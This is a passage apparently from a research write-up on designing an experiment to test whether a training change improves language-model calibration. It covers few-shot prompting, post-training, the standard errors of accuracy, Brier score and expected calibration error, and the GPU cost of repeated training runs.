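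Before post-training, the model can't reliably follow instructions, so each prompt should include a few solved examples with stated probabilities. Every version of the model should get the same examples, which should include both high and low confidence.

Every version should also go through the same post-training. Repeating this step with a reward only for right answers would be worthwhile, because many developers use such rewards and they can damage calibration. An improvement that remained after this training would be much more useful in practice.

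#### How large a difference the experiment could detect

With 1,000 questions, the measured share of right answers has a standard error of

√(a × (1 − a)/1,000)

where a is the true share. This is 1.4 percentage points when the model is right 75% of the time, and never more than 1.6. If the developer splits the questions evenly among ten subjects, it rises to about 4.3 points for each subject, too large to detect small differences between them.

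For the slightly overconfident model in the earlier example, the Brier score has a standard error of about 0.008. Comparing two models is more precise when both answer the same questions. If they also get the same ones right, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.006. The rise from 0.171 to 0.190 in the example would then be more than three standard errors, which is large enough to trust.

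The expected calibration error needs more careful interpretation, because chance alone pushes it above zero. With 100 questions in each of ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.03 on average, so a drop from 0.05 to 0.04 would be weak evidence of better calibration.

These errors reflect only the variation from the choice of questions. Two models can also differ because their training text was shuffled differently, so the developer should train each version at least three times. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, twelve runs of 100 billion tokens each would take roughly 44,000 GPU-hours, or about $76,000 at the price they assumed.

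Testing a much smaller model would save money but could miss a real effect. In the SYNTH experiment, expressions of doubt were related to accuracy only in the larger models, not at 56 million parameters.
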